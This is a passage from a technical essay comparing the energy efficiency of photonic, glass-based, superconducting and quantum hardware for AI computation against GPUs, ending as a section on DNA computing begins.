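Brightness cannot be negative, so designers usually represent negative weights by subtracting one detector's current from another's. Coherent circuits instead use a single wavelength and represent the sign of a weight by the phase of the light wave, as *Noise-resilient and high-speed deep learning with coherent silicon photonics* explains. Their usual building block is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves. They reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay.

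Each kind of optical component has a weakness. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the photonics company Lightelligence, describes interferometers as flexible but large. Ring-shaped resonators are much more compact, but small temperature changes disturb them. Materials that switch between two solid states can store a weight with almost no power, but they switch slowly and wear out.

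The multiplication uses little energy because the light only passes through the circuit. Most of the energy goes to the electronics at either end, which turn each digital input into a voltage for a modulator and each detector's current back into a digital number. If one input conversion and one output conversion together take energy e, a circuit of width N uses N × e for N² multiply-accumulates, or e/N for each. Doubling the width halves the energy per operation, so the case for optical computing depends on building wide circuits.

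The laser, the memory that supplies the numbers and the circuits that hold each weight steady also use energy. *A New Kind of Computer*, a post by the photonics company Lightmatter, says that the company's processor has roughly a million optical parts and must actively stabilise every one.

### How photon noise limits precision

Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so a count of n photons varies by about √n, as the number of ions at an analog synapse does. A precision of b bits (2^b levels) therefore requires about

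n = (2^b)² = 4^b photons.

Each extra bit of precision requires four times as much light. A photon at 1,550 nanometres, the wavelength used in telecommunications, carries 1.28 × 10^-19 joules. The table gives the resulting minimum energy for a circuit with 128 inputs.

| Precision of each output | Photons per output | Joules per output | Joules per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 2.6 × 10^-19 |
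| 8 bits | 65,536 | 8.4 × 10^-15 | 6.6 × 10^-17 |
| 12 bits | 17 million | 2.1 × 10^-12 | 1.7 × 10^-14 |
| 16 bits | 4.3 billion | 5.5 × 10^-10 | 4.3 × 10^-12 |

An H100 at its peak uses 1.4 × 10^-12 joules for a 16-bit multiply-accumulate. The minimum energy for a multiply-accumulate with light is about 20,000 times lower than this at 8 bits, but three times higher at 16 bits. Because the noise affects the sum and not each product, a wide circuit can use very few photons per multiplication. At 4 bits, a circuit with 1,024 inputs would need a quarter of a photon per multiplication.

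Real circuits need more light, because some of it escapes and detectors add noise. Digital circuits also gain precision more easily, since each extra bit needs only some additional wires and gates. Skalli and Brunner (2026) say in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance* that digital encoding is fundamentally better once a task needs precision finer than one part in 10,000, or about 13 bits. Neural networks often need much less precision, so Lightmatter regards AI's move from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic as an opportunity.

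### The two processors of April 2025

In April 2025 *Nature* published papers on two optical processors much larger than earlier laboratory circuits. Lightmatter's processor, Envise, has four optical cores that each hold a matrix of 128 × 128 weights, with electronic control chips stacked against them. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that it ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that learns to play Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that a version of ResNet, without retraining, reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy it has with 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

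Lightmatter achieved this with a number format suited to analog circuits. An ordinary floating-point number has its own exponent, which sets its scale. Lightmatter's format gives each block of numbers a shared exponent, chosen to fit the largest, so the optical core handles only values within a fixed range. Small numbers lose detail when they are in the same block as a large one.

Sums also need more precision than their inputs. The exact total of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can need 23 bits, far more than a fast converter can measure. Lightmatter amplifies the analog signal before conversion, so that the converter can detect smaller variations, and divides the result by the same factor afterwards. Amplification can push the largest sums beyond the converter's range, so engineers have to choose the factor carefully.

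Envise performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Its efficiency is

65.5 × 10^12 ÷ 79.6 = 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule,

about 60 percent of the H100's peak of 1.4 × 10^12. The comparison is somewhat generous to Envise, because each number in an H100's 16-bit format has its own exponent.

By the same figures, little of the energy depends on the light. Four cores with 16,384 weights each perform 131,072 operations per pass, so at 65.5 trillion operations per second, each core processes a vector every 2 nanoseconds. One pass through one core uses 40 billionths of a joule, or about 310 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each pair of one input and one output. This is about 37,000 times the photon minimum for an 8-bit output, so better converters and control circuits could save a great deal of energy before photon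 noise became the obstacle.

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, has a single core of 64 × 64 weights and more than 16,000 optical components. Its outputs are accurate to 7.61 bits on average. It is built for low latency and takes 3 nanoseconds per cycle, or about five clock cycles of an H100.

PACE solves Ising problems, in which the goal is to set many linked two-valued variables so that the total energy is as low as possible. Planning problems in logistics can take this form. Each variable enters the core as a light or dark beam. The core multiplies the beams by the weights, and electronics compare each total with a threshold to set the next beams light or dark. The cycle repeats until the pattern settles. Some noise can help the system escape a poor solution, so PACE adjusts its noise deliberately.

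Reports differ on how much faster PACE is. Dumé gives 5 nanoseconds for an Ising problem, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* uses the figure of 500 for a comparison with small circuits and single optical components, while Liu and colleagues claim a hundredfold advantage over commercial GPUs. PACE completes one cycle every 3 nanoseconds, so Dumé's 5 nanoseconds is less than two cycles and probably describes one step, not a complete solution. At that rate, PACE performs 2.7 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,500 of a Rubin chip's 16-bit peak.

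Both processors use silicon. The companies used standard CMOS manufacturing, and the six chips in Lightmatter's package contain 50 billion transistors. Lightmatter's description of its processor as a "non-transistor-based technology" is accurate only for the multiplication.

Two systems from 2026 are easier to program or install, but much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical processor fitted into a standard server rack and connected to PyTorch, which many researchers use to write neural networks. Its optical core has nine inputs and three outputs, or 27 weights. *LightIN* (2026) describes a chip that engineers can reconfigure to multiply matrices, route signals or encrypt data. The chip uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, equivalent to 1.1 × 10^12 operations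 per joule.

| Processor | Optical core | Precision | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envise (Lightmatter) | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit, shared exponents | 6.6 × 10^13 | 8.2 × 10^11 |
| PACE (Lightelligence) | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | 2.7 × 10^12 | – |
| LightIN | 4 × 4 | 6.22 bits | 1.9 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| H100 | None | 16-bit floating-point | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 |

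The optical processors are close in efficiency to the H100, which dates from 2022, though researchers have often forecast that optical computing would be orders of magnitude better. Skalli and Brunner likewise note that Lightmatter's results fall several orders of magnitude short of the efficiencies other researchers had extrapolated from small experiments.

### Counting operations in LightGen

Some optical systems do most of a task in light rather than as separate multiplications, so their operations are hard to count. LightGen, a chip that Chen and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, generates images, changes their style and removes noise. Its diffractive layers are patterned surfaces that bend light so that it spreads and interferes on the way to the next surface. The researchers calculated the chip's throughput by treating these layers as one matrix that connects every input pixel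 to every output pixel, and compared the result with the specifications of Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100.

Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* that a count of this kind describes the hardware but not how much digital computation it replaces. To test that directly, they propose removing the optical part, training ordinary digital networks in its place and finding the smallest one that does equally well. None of the 16 recent papers they examined on this kind of optical computing, including LightGen's, had run this test.

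They tried the test on a different optical image generator, published in *Nature* by Aydogan Ozcan's group. A digital network prepares a pattern of 32 × 32 values, a light modulator displays it enlarged to 320 × 320 pixels, and the light forms a picture of a handwritten digit on a sensor of the same size. They scored the pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. A simulation of the optics scored 92.9. A digital network with two layers of weights scored 91.0 using about a million operations per image, and a small network of a type designed for images scored 35.7.

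If every pixel of the modulator counted as connected to every pixel of the sensor, the optics in that system would perform 10^10 multiplications per image, about 20,000 times as many as the digital network that matched it. This does not prove that LightGen's count is inflated to the same degree. LightGen's paper also has better evidence, a comparison of time and energy per image with StyleGAN, a digital image generator, running on an A100 at comparable quality. But StyleGAN replaces the whole system, so the comparison does not show whether a small digital network could have done the optical part with as little time and energy.

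### The cost of cutting a matrix into tiles

Matrices in large AI models are much wider than any existing optical core. A processor must therefore cut each matrix into tiles that fit the core and handle them one by one. Skalli and Brunner argue that this step, which many projections leave out, could cancel the energy advantage of light.

Suppose a matrix is N wide and the core is L wide. The matrix then needs (N/L)² tiles, and each tile needs L input conversions and L output conversions. The total is

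(N/L)² × 2L = 2N²/L,

compared with 2N for a core that could hold the whole matrix. The ratio between them is N/L. For a 16,384-wide matrix on a 128-wide core, there are 128² = 16,384 tiles, which need 4.2 million conversions. A full-size core would need 32,768, or 128 times fewer. With a core of fixed size, the number of conversions grows as the square of the matrix's width, like the number of operations in a digital chip, so larger networks bring no further saving.

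If a full-size core, 16,384 wide, used the same 310 picojoules per input-output pair as Envise, it would perform about 10^14 operations per joule, 75 times the H100's peak. But each of Lightmatter's cores occupies 14 × 25 millimetres. At the same density, the full-size core would cover 5.7 square metres, or about 80 silicon wafers, and would have 268 million weights to keep stable. Lightmatter's team projects that its architecture could grow to 512 × 512 on one chip. Even at that size, the processor would need 32 times as many conversions as a full-size core for the same number of operations.

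Designers could use fewer conversions by splitting each input beam among several cores and adding the cores' outputs before measuring them. That amounts to building a larger core from smaller ones, so it has the same problems of area and lost light.

Tiling also brings back the memory bottleneck, because the core has to load new weights for every tile. Reading a 16-bit weight from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, while Envise uses 2.4 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate. The processor therefore has to apply each weight to many input vectors before replacing it. Keeping all 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B in optical cores at once would take about a million Lightmatter packages, which would draw 85 megawatts.

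Skalli and Brunner raise two further objections to common claims:

- **Speed.** Optical components can in principle handle trillions of signals per second, but the data usually comes from electronics, and no existing electronic system can feed large numbers of modulators at even a tenth of that rate.
- **Isolated components.** The most efficient optical switches are resonators that respond to an extremely narrow range of wavelengths. Small manufacturing differences and temperature changes make it practically impossible to connect many of them.

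They still consider the field worth pursuing and cite an error-tolerant design that runs networks more than 100 layers deep. They recommend building much larger cores, perhaps in three dimensions, where heat limits optical circuits less than it limits stacked electronic ones. A block of optical circuits loses light mainly by scattering, which does not heat the block, and the lasers and detectors can sit on the surface, where they are easy to cool. But existing three-dimensional optical circuits lose too much light, and engineers cannot reprogram them on the scale required.

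For now, companies are using light mainly for communication. According to Skalli and Brunner, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC are exploring optics to carry data to and from electronic processors. Lightmatter now says that its business is connecting chips and that its optical processor is research for the future.

### Neural networks fixed in glass

The strongest case for much greater headroom relies on hardware that can't be reprogrammed. Companies now train one large network, called a foundation model, and use it unchanged for many tasks. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a model permanently into hardware that would be replaced about once a year. Because the hardware would hold the whole network at once, it would need no tiles or separate memory for weights.

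The main example is a long glass tube containing a tiny pattern of variations in refractive index, which measures how much the glass slows light. A modulator array would encode the input in a laser pulse, the pattern would scatter the light so that it interfered with itself, and detectors at the far end would read the answer.

Fixed patterns can be much denser than programmable ones. The largest commercial light modulators have about 10^7 pixels, while a patterned surface the size of a 300-millimetre wafer could hold more than 10^12.

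A feature must be roughly as large as the wavelength of light to affect it reliably, so the calculation allows one parameter per cubic wavelength. Light of 1,550 nanometres has a wavelength of about 1 micrometre inside glass, which makes the volume for 10^15 parameters

10^15 × (10^-6 metres)³ = 10^-3 cubic metres,

or one litre. A brain of about 1.5 litres has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so the glass would be about as dense as the brain or somewhat denser. At 10^18 parameters it would fill a cubic metre. (The paper's appendix also describes a tube of 5 by 5 centimetres and 50 metres long for that number, but such a tube has only an eighth of the necessary volume.)

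The light must also interact nonlinearly with the glass, so that the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs. The tube for 10^15 parameters would have 10^5 inputs and 10^5 outputs. If it were linear, a matrix of 10^10 numbers would describe everything it did, and nearly all of its parameters would be redundant.

Very intense light can supply the nonlinearity, because it slightly changes the refractive index of glass. This is called the Kerr effect. Wright and colleagues require the change to delay the light by one full wavelength over the length of the tube, which takes a peak power of

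power = λ × A ÷ (n₂ × L),

where λ is the wavelength, A is the tube's cross-section, L is its length and n₂ measures the strength of the effect in glass. From 10^12 to 10^15 parameters, the cross-section grows 100-fold and the length tenfold, so the power grows only tenfold. The number of inputs and outputs, and with it the energy for conversions, also grows tenfold in their design. The total energy per pass therefore rises as the cube root of the number of parameters, while in a digital chip it rises in proportion to that number.

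The table shows their estimates. The last column is a separate calculation from the ceiling for conventional silicon, using four-bit arithmetic and leaving out memory.

| Parameters | Volume of glass | Time per pass | Energy, glass | Energy, current GPUs | Energy, silicon ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 millilitre | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 millijoules | 1 joule | 0.2 millijoules |
| 10^15 | 1 litre | 1 microsecond | 1 millijoule | 1,000 joules | 0.2 joules |
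| 10^18 | 1,000 litres | 10 microseconds | 10 millijoules | 1 million joules | 210 joules |

At 10^12 parameters, roughly the size of today's largest models, glass would use 10,000 times less energy than GPUs, but still about half as much as the best possible silicon. Light itself gives a large advantage only in much bigger networks. If one pass through a network of 10^15 parameters did the work of one 10-millisecond stage in the brain, glass would run 10,000 times faster than the brain.

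The estimates may make glass look better than it is. They treat each cubic wavelength of glass as equivalent to one weight in a digital network, and Ma and colleagues warn against counting hardware features this way. Wright and colleagues accept that the comparison is partly misleading, and say their figures for the supporting electronics may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Some of the benefit comes from fixing the weights, which silicon chips can also do. The company Taalas has built a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired in. It runs the model about ten times faster than GPUs do, on a tenth of the power. The designers of another hard-wired chip expect a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency.

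Nobody has built a glass network of this kind, and the obstacles are severe:

- **Nonlinearity.** The peak power ranges from 44 million watts for the smallest tube to 4.5 billion for the largest. Each pulse lasts only a trillionth of a second, so the average can stay at 1 kilowatt, but heating would still alter the glass. Light that scattered out of the tube would weaken the effect, and amplifying it along the way would use more energy.
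- **Fabrication.** Writing 10^15 features one at a time within a year would require 32 million per second, placed accurately in three dimensions. One badly placed defect could scatter light and spoil the result.
- **Training.** Engineers would have to find the right pattern by simulation before making the glass. Even at one operation per parameter, passing 10^13 tokens of text through 10^15 parameters takes 10^28 operations, about the point at which data movement starts to waste a silicon cluster's capacity. Simulating the light accurately would take far more.

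Each finished piece of glass would also differ slightly from the simulation and from other copies. Wright and colleagues suggest correcting these differences with small digital networks at either end, or leaving a small fraction of the parameters adjustable. For networks too large to simulate, they suggest joining thousands of separate glass blocks and training only the digital system that coordinates them.

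A perfect block could process an input in a microsecond, which a brain cannot do, but it would still lack some of a brain's abilities. Light passes through 10 metres of glass in 50 nanoseconds and leaves no trace, so electronics would have to store anything the system needed to remember between passes. Apart from any adjustable parameters, the weights could not change with experience the way synapses do.

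## Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits, like optical processors, avoid the energy needed to charge wires. Optical processors spend most of their energy converting signals between light and electronics, but superconducting circuits stay electronic throughout and can run ordinary digital programs. They work only near absolute zero, so their total power use includes refrigeration.

### A bit made of magnetic flux

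Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Niobium, the usual choice for circuits, does so below 9.3 kelvin, and liquid helium keeps it at about 4.2 kelvin. A current in a ring of such metal flows indefinitely without a power supply. The magnetic flux through the ring can only be a whole multiple of the flux quantum,

Φ₀ = h ÷ 2e = 2.07 × 10^-15 webers,

where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. A ring that holds one quantum can represent a 1, and an empty ring a 0.

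The switch is a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a barrier about a nanometre thick. Pairs of electrons cross the barrier without any voltage while the current stays below a critical value, I_c. When the current exceeds that value, a brief voltage pulse appears and one flux quantum passes into or out of the ring. A typical pulse reaches 1 millivolt and lasts 2 picoseconds (Mustafa and Köse, 2026, *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*). Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^-15 volt-seconds, which is about one flux quantum, because a weber is a volt-second.

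Each switch uses about I_c × Φ₀ of energy, where I_c is the critical current and Φ₀ is the magnetic flux quantum. A critical current of 50 microamperes gives 10^-19 joules. imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* gives 2 × 10^-20 joules, which implies a critical current of about 10 microamperes.

The energy saving is even larger in the wires. The energy lost in charging a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 1 millivolt reduces the loss by a factor of 490,000. For a wire of ordinary capacitance, the energy of a signal that travels 1 millimetre falls from 10^-13 joules to 2 × 10^-19 joules. A superconducting wire loses hardly any of that energy, so nearly all the heat comes from the junctions.

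### Fast pulses and slow clocks

In single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic, a pulse during a clock period means 1 and no pulse means 0. A gate holds incoming pulses in small rings until a clock pulse releases the result. Since almost every gate waits for the clock, designers must add storage elements so that signals on different paths arrive together. Most gates can drive only one other gate, so sending a signal to two places takes an extra circuit.

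The fastest processor that Mustafa and Köse describe handles 8-bit numbers at 57.2 gigahertz and uses 11.2 milliwatts, or 2 × 10^-13 joules per clock cycle. At 10^-19 joules per switch, that is enough energy to switch a junction two million times, far more than an 8-bit processor needs. The original form of SFQ logic supplies current through resistors, which waste power even when nothing switches, but newer forms avoid most of this loss.

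The adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) uses the same junctions but avoids sudden switching. Its state behaves like a ball in a valley. An alternating clock current slowly raises a ridge in the middle while a small input current tilts the valley, so the ball settles on the left for 0 or on the right for 1. When the clock lowers the ridge, most of the energy flows back into the clock circuit, and a slower clock loses less of it.

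*Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) cites a measured loss per bit at 5 gigahertz of about a tenth of I_c × Φ₀, the critical current times the magnetic flux quantum. That is 10^-20 joules at 50 microamperes. MANA, a 4-bit AQFP processor, has more than 20,000 junctions, according to *Characterization of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametrons in the MIT LL SFQ5ee+ Process* (2024). MANA's designers put the energy at 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction, about 35 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin.

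Ordinary AQFP gates cannot get much closer to the limit. The basic gate takes a majority vote of three inputs, and the result pushes back on any outvoted input, leaving it on the wrong side of its ridge. When the ridge falls, that input drops suddenly and releases heat. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) proposes copying the inputs and erasing the copies in a special gate, which in theory releases only the Landauer minimum. With realistic manufacturing differences across a billion devices, the modeled heat is about seven times that minimum. Herr also estimates that such circuits would need about 1,000 times the chip area of SFQ circuits to compute at the same rate.

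The largest superconducting circuits are much simpler than processors. In *AC-Biased Shift Registers as Fabrication Process Benchmark Circuits*, Semenov, Polyakov and Tolpygo (2017) tested a shift register with about 809,000 junctions. A shift register only passes bits along a line. *Planar Josephson junctions for sensors and electronics* (2025) still put the number of junctions on one chip at just under a million. An H100 has more than 80,000 times as many transistors.

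Neural networks on superconducting logic have mostly been small image classifiers. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) proposes a generative model for such circuits and identifies no earlier one. The model represents each number by the share of 1s in a random stream of bits. A single AND gate can then multiply two numbers, because independent streams with shares p and q both have a 1 in a share p × q of positions. This suits superconducting logic, which has very fast gates but few of them.

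### The cost of cooling

A refrigerator moves heat from a cold place to a warm one, and the second law of thermodynamics sets the least work this takes. To remove heat Q at temperature T_c and release it at T_h, an ideal refrigerator needs

W = Q × (T_h − T_c) ÷ T_c.

An ideal refrigerator working between 4.2 and 300 kelvin needs 70.4 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. Erasing one bit at 4.2 kelvin releases at least 4.0 × 10^-23 joules, 1/71 of the minimum at 300 kelvin. Removing that heat takes another 70.4 × 4.0 × 10^-23 = 2.83 × 10^-21 joules. The minimum total is therefore 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the same as for erasing the bit at 300 kelvin. Cold circuits can use less energy than silicon only by operating closer to the limit than silicon does.

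Real refrigerators need more work than this. At 4 kelvin, small ones reach about 1 percent of ideal efficiency and the largest helium plants up to 35 percent, so removing one joule of heat takes between 200 and 7,000 joules of work. imec assumes 500 joules in its plans, or 14 percent of ideal efficiency. The table applies imec's 500-joule figure to the switching energies above.

| Switch | Joules at 4.2 K | Joules with cooling |
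|---|---|---|
| AQFP erasure, Herr's model | 2.8 × 10^-22 | 1.4 × 10^-19 |
| AQFP junction in MANA | 1.4 × 10^-21 | 7 × 10^-19 |
| SFQ junction, imec's figure | 2 × 10^-20 | 10^-17 |
| SFQ junction, 50 microamperes | 10^-19 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| Current CMOS gate | – | 10^-16 to 10^-13 |

Even including cooling, an SFQ junction uses less energy than a current silicon gate, though its advantage over the best gates may be only a factor of two. The AQFP's advantage is two to five orders of magnitude. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* cites an estimate of seven orders for some algorithms, but the figures for MANA's junctions do not support it. Silicon could catch up with SFQ switches, since Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor could eventually switch with 10^-18 joules or less. Superconducting wires are a more lasting advantage. Including cooling, sending a signal 1 millimetre takes at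 most 10^-16 joules, a thousand times less than in a conventional chip today.

Scale matters more for superconducting circuits than for other substrates. With a small refrigerator that uses 7,000 joules per joule of heat removed, a 50-microampere junction would use 7 × 10^-16 joules per switch, more than the best silicon gates. imec calculates that a superconducting AI system becomes more efficient than a conventional one at tens to hundreds of petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s), or tens to hundreds of brains at the working figure.

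### Large devices, little memory and hot cables

A ring can store a flux quantum, Φ₀, only if its inductance L and critical current I_c satisfy L × I_c > Φ₀. At a critical current of 100 microamperes, the ring needs at least 21 picohenries, which takes a relatively long strip of wire. Reducing the critical current saves energy but requires more inductance and therefore a larger ring.

*Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram, 2026) gives the example of a 32-bit SFQ multiplier that covers 550 square millimetres and needs about 85 amperes of supply current. By Ho and colleagues' transistor count, a silicon multiplier of that width would need about 19,000 transistors. A modern chip fits that many into roughly a ten-thousandth of a square millimetre, not counting wiring and registers.

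Razmkhah and colleagues propose replacing the wire inductors with vertical stacks of junctions and adding a second type of junction that supplies part of the current each ring needs. They project that these changes would increase density a hundredfold and cut supply current to a fifth. So far they have only simulated the circuits, and the layered junctions lack a manufacturing process suitable for large chips.

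Stray magnetic fields can also disable circuits. As the metal cools, magnetic flux can get stuck at defects and stop nearby circuits from working until someone warms the chip and cools it again. Designers cut gaps in the metal to catch the flux, but *Characterization of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametrons in the MIT LL SFQ5ee+ Process* found that denser AQFP circuits trapped it significantly more often. *Characterization of Flux Trapping in and Fabrication of Large-Scale Superconductor Circuits* (2025) studied the problem in circuits with 108,500 junctions and concluded that outperforming CMOS would take millions of junctions.

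Memory is an even greater difficulty for brain-scale computation. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes imec's superconducting memory, which stores 4 megabytes per square centimetre. This is 600 times denser than older superconducting memory, but silicon memory of the 5-nanometre generation stores about 450 megabytes in the same area. Storing the 50 terabytes needed for 10^14 synapses in imec's memory would take 1,250 square metres, the area of nearly 18,000 silicon wafers.

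Data can instead be kept in ordinary memory outside the cold region, but a cable that carries data also conducts heat inwards. Mustafa and Köse cite a cable from 4 kelvin to room temperature that carries 10 billion bits per second and adds 1,118 microwatts of heat. That is 1.1 × 10^-13 joules per bit, or 5.6 × 10^-11 including the energy used for cooling, which is about 11 times what a conventional chip uses to read a bit from main memory. Amplifying a 1-millivolt pulse to the roughly 1 volt that CMOS needs releases more heat, and the amplifiers that produce the highest voltages are slower than the superconducting logic.

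### A data centre in a shoebox

imec has designed an AI computer that tries to solve these problems together. It replaces niobium with niobium titanium nitride, which tolerates 420 °C and therefore standard chip-factory processes. Its planned density of 4 million junctions per square millimetre is 300 times that of the 2017 shift registers, though silicon is still about 40 times denser. According to EEJournal's *Imec demonstrates core building blocks* (2024), imec has made the wires, junctions and capacitors. The processor chip would need hundreds of millions of these parts to work together.

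The full design stacks 100 boards in the volume of a shoebox, with a refrigerator the size of three server racks. It would perform 2 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second and release 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature, for 500 kilowatts at room temperature. That gives

2 × 10^19 ÷ 500,000 = 4 × 10^13 operations per joule,

which is 28 times the H100's efficiency and 25 times that of a Rubin data centre. (imec also advertises more than 100 trillion operations per joule, but only its count of 8-bit operations with skipped zeros reaches that figure.) Even with its refrigerator, the design would roughly match a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. It would still be about seven times below the 16-bit ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for silicon.

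The heat budget looks tight. One kilowatt allows 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, or 2,500 junction switches at imec's figure for switching energy. A multiply-accumulate circuit in Kundu and colleagues' design has about 8,000 junctions and performs two operations per cycle, so its budget is 5,000 switches per cycle. If more than five-eighths of the junctions switched each cycle, arithmetic alone would use up the budget and leave nothing for memory or data links.

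The stack's small size may matter more than its energy saving. Matching its peak performance would take 5,000 Rubin chips in about 70 racks, while a signal could cross the shoebox-sized stack in a few nanoseconds. That would remove much of the delay that prevents a silicon cluster from running one mind very quickly.

But the weights still have to come from memory. Kundu and colleagues put 2 terabytes of conventional memory beside each board at 77 kelvin, where cooling takes much less power, and connect it with short wires across a glass bridge. For the same traffic, long cables of the kind Mustafa and Köse describe would add about 27 watts of heat per board, and each board's share of the heat budget is only 10 watts. The design sends 20 terabytes per second to each board's cold chips, though the 20,000 wires listed for this, at a billion bits per second each, would carry only an eighth of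 that. At 20 terabytes per second per board, 100 boards would take 25 milliseconds to read a 50-terabyte network, so they could run it at 40 steps per second, less than half the brain's pace.

Kundu and colleagues also modelled 64 superconducting processors against 64 H100s, assuming that each superconducting processor can read 16 terabytes per second from memory, 34 times the baseline of 0.47. In the model, the superconducting system trained language models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster and ran them 9 to 11 times faster. With that much bandwidth, the 50-terabyte network could run at up to 2,000 steps per second, 20 times the brain's pace. A Rubin chip already reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so the modelled advantage would be much smaller against current hardware.

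Two of the design's developers, Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, later helped found Snowcap Compute. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports the company's claim that its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, counting the power used for cooling. That agrees with the calculation for imec's design, but both figures are projections. Snowcap planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026 and complete systems later.

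### Neurons that signal with single photons

Jeff Shainline and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a different approach, using superconductors to imitate neurons instead of logic gates. In their superconducting optoelectronic networks, electronic circuits do the computing and light carries the spikes:

1. A neuron that fires produces a flash of light, and waveguides carry it to many synapses.
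2. At each synapse, a thin superconducting strip detects a single photon and triggers a circuit of Josephson junctions.
3. The circuit adds current to a superconducting ring. The weight of the synapse determines how much.
4. Other rings combine these currents, as dendrites do. When the total passes a threshold, a junction switches and the neuron produces its own flash.

*Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020) points out that one photon per synapse is the least light that can carry a spike, and that the synapse needs no power to keep its weight, whereas a brain uses a large share of its energy to maintain resting voltages. Light also reaches thousands of destinations without the wiring that would slow an electronic circuit. *Phenomenological Model of Superconducting Optoelectronic Loop Neurons* (2022) states the goal of building systems comparable to the human brain in scale and complexity.

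Producing the light is the hardest part, according to *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* (2018). Each photon carries about 1.3 × 10^-19 joules. If 1 percent of the electrical energy ended up in detected photons, a spike arrival would use 6 × 10^-15 joules, including cooling, compared with 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-12 joules in the brain. At 0.01 percent, it would use 6 × 10^-13 joules, and the advantage could disappear. The detectors and rings would use additional energy in both cases.

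Shainline now runs Great Sky, a company trying to commercialise these networks. *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reports that it raised $14 million and claims to process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on GPUs. In a more modest public demonstration in October 2026, the company's largest chip so far classified anomalies and predicted disruptions in data from a fusion reactor at a million samples per second (Business News This Week, *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*). At that rate, an ordinary gigahertz processor has a thousand clock cycles for each sample, so the speed alone does not show that the task needs superconductors.

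The company planned a December demonstration of a network ten times larger. On 1 December it announced a partnership with imec to develop proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with CMOS, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. CMOS would provide programming and control, so this brain-like machine would still depend partly on silicon.

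### Why quantum computers do not supply general parallel throughput

Many quantum computers also use Josephson junctions, but their bits (qubits) can be in combinations of 0 and 1. The state of n qubits assigns a number called an amplitude to each of the 2^n possible readings. Fifty qubits have about 10^15 amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. This led to the popular idea that a 50-qubit computer performs 10^15 calculations at once.

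A quantum computer's ability to apply a function to many inputs at once does not increase its general throughput, because measurement returns only one of the possible readings and the rest are lost. The probability of each reading is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If a quantum computer applied a function to a million inputs at once, measuring the result would give the answer for one random input. An ordinary computer could do the same by choosing an input at random and running the function once.

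Useful quantum algorithms make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, which works only for problems with a suitable structure. Factoring large numbers and simulating molecules are the best-known examples. For a search with no such structure, Grover's algorithm checks N possibilities in about 0.8 × √N steps, and no quantum method can do fundamentally better. If each step took a millisecond and a conventional chip checked 10^12 possibilities per second, the two machines would take equally long, about two weeks, to search 2.5 × 10^18 possibilities. The quantum computer would be faster only for larger searches. Using 100 quantum computers would make the search only ten times faster, whereas using 100 conventional chips would make it 100 times faster.

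Qubits also lose their state easily. Error correction uses many physical qubits, often hundreds or more, for each reliable one, and a conventional computer must continually work out which errors have occurred. Mustafa and Köse describe fast links to GPUs for this purpose. Many of these machines also need temperatures of about 20 millikelvin. At that temperature, cooling takes roughly a billion watts for each watt of heat removed, according to Cold Facts' *refrigeration systems for quantum cryogenic computing* (2021). A quantum computer may justify using that much power for the right problem, but neural network arithmetic is not known to be such a problem.

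## Computing with DNA

DNA computing is a cruder form of parallelism than quantum computing, but it is not limited to a single random reading. A chemist can fill a tube with trillions of molecules that represent different candidate answers, then remove the wrong ones. Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, first did this in 1994.

### Adleman's seven-city problem

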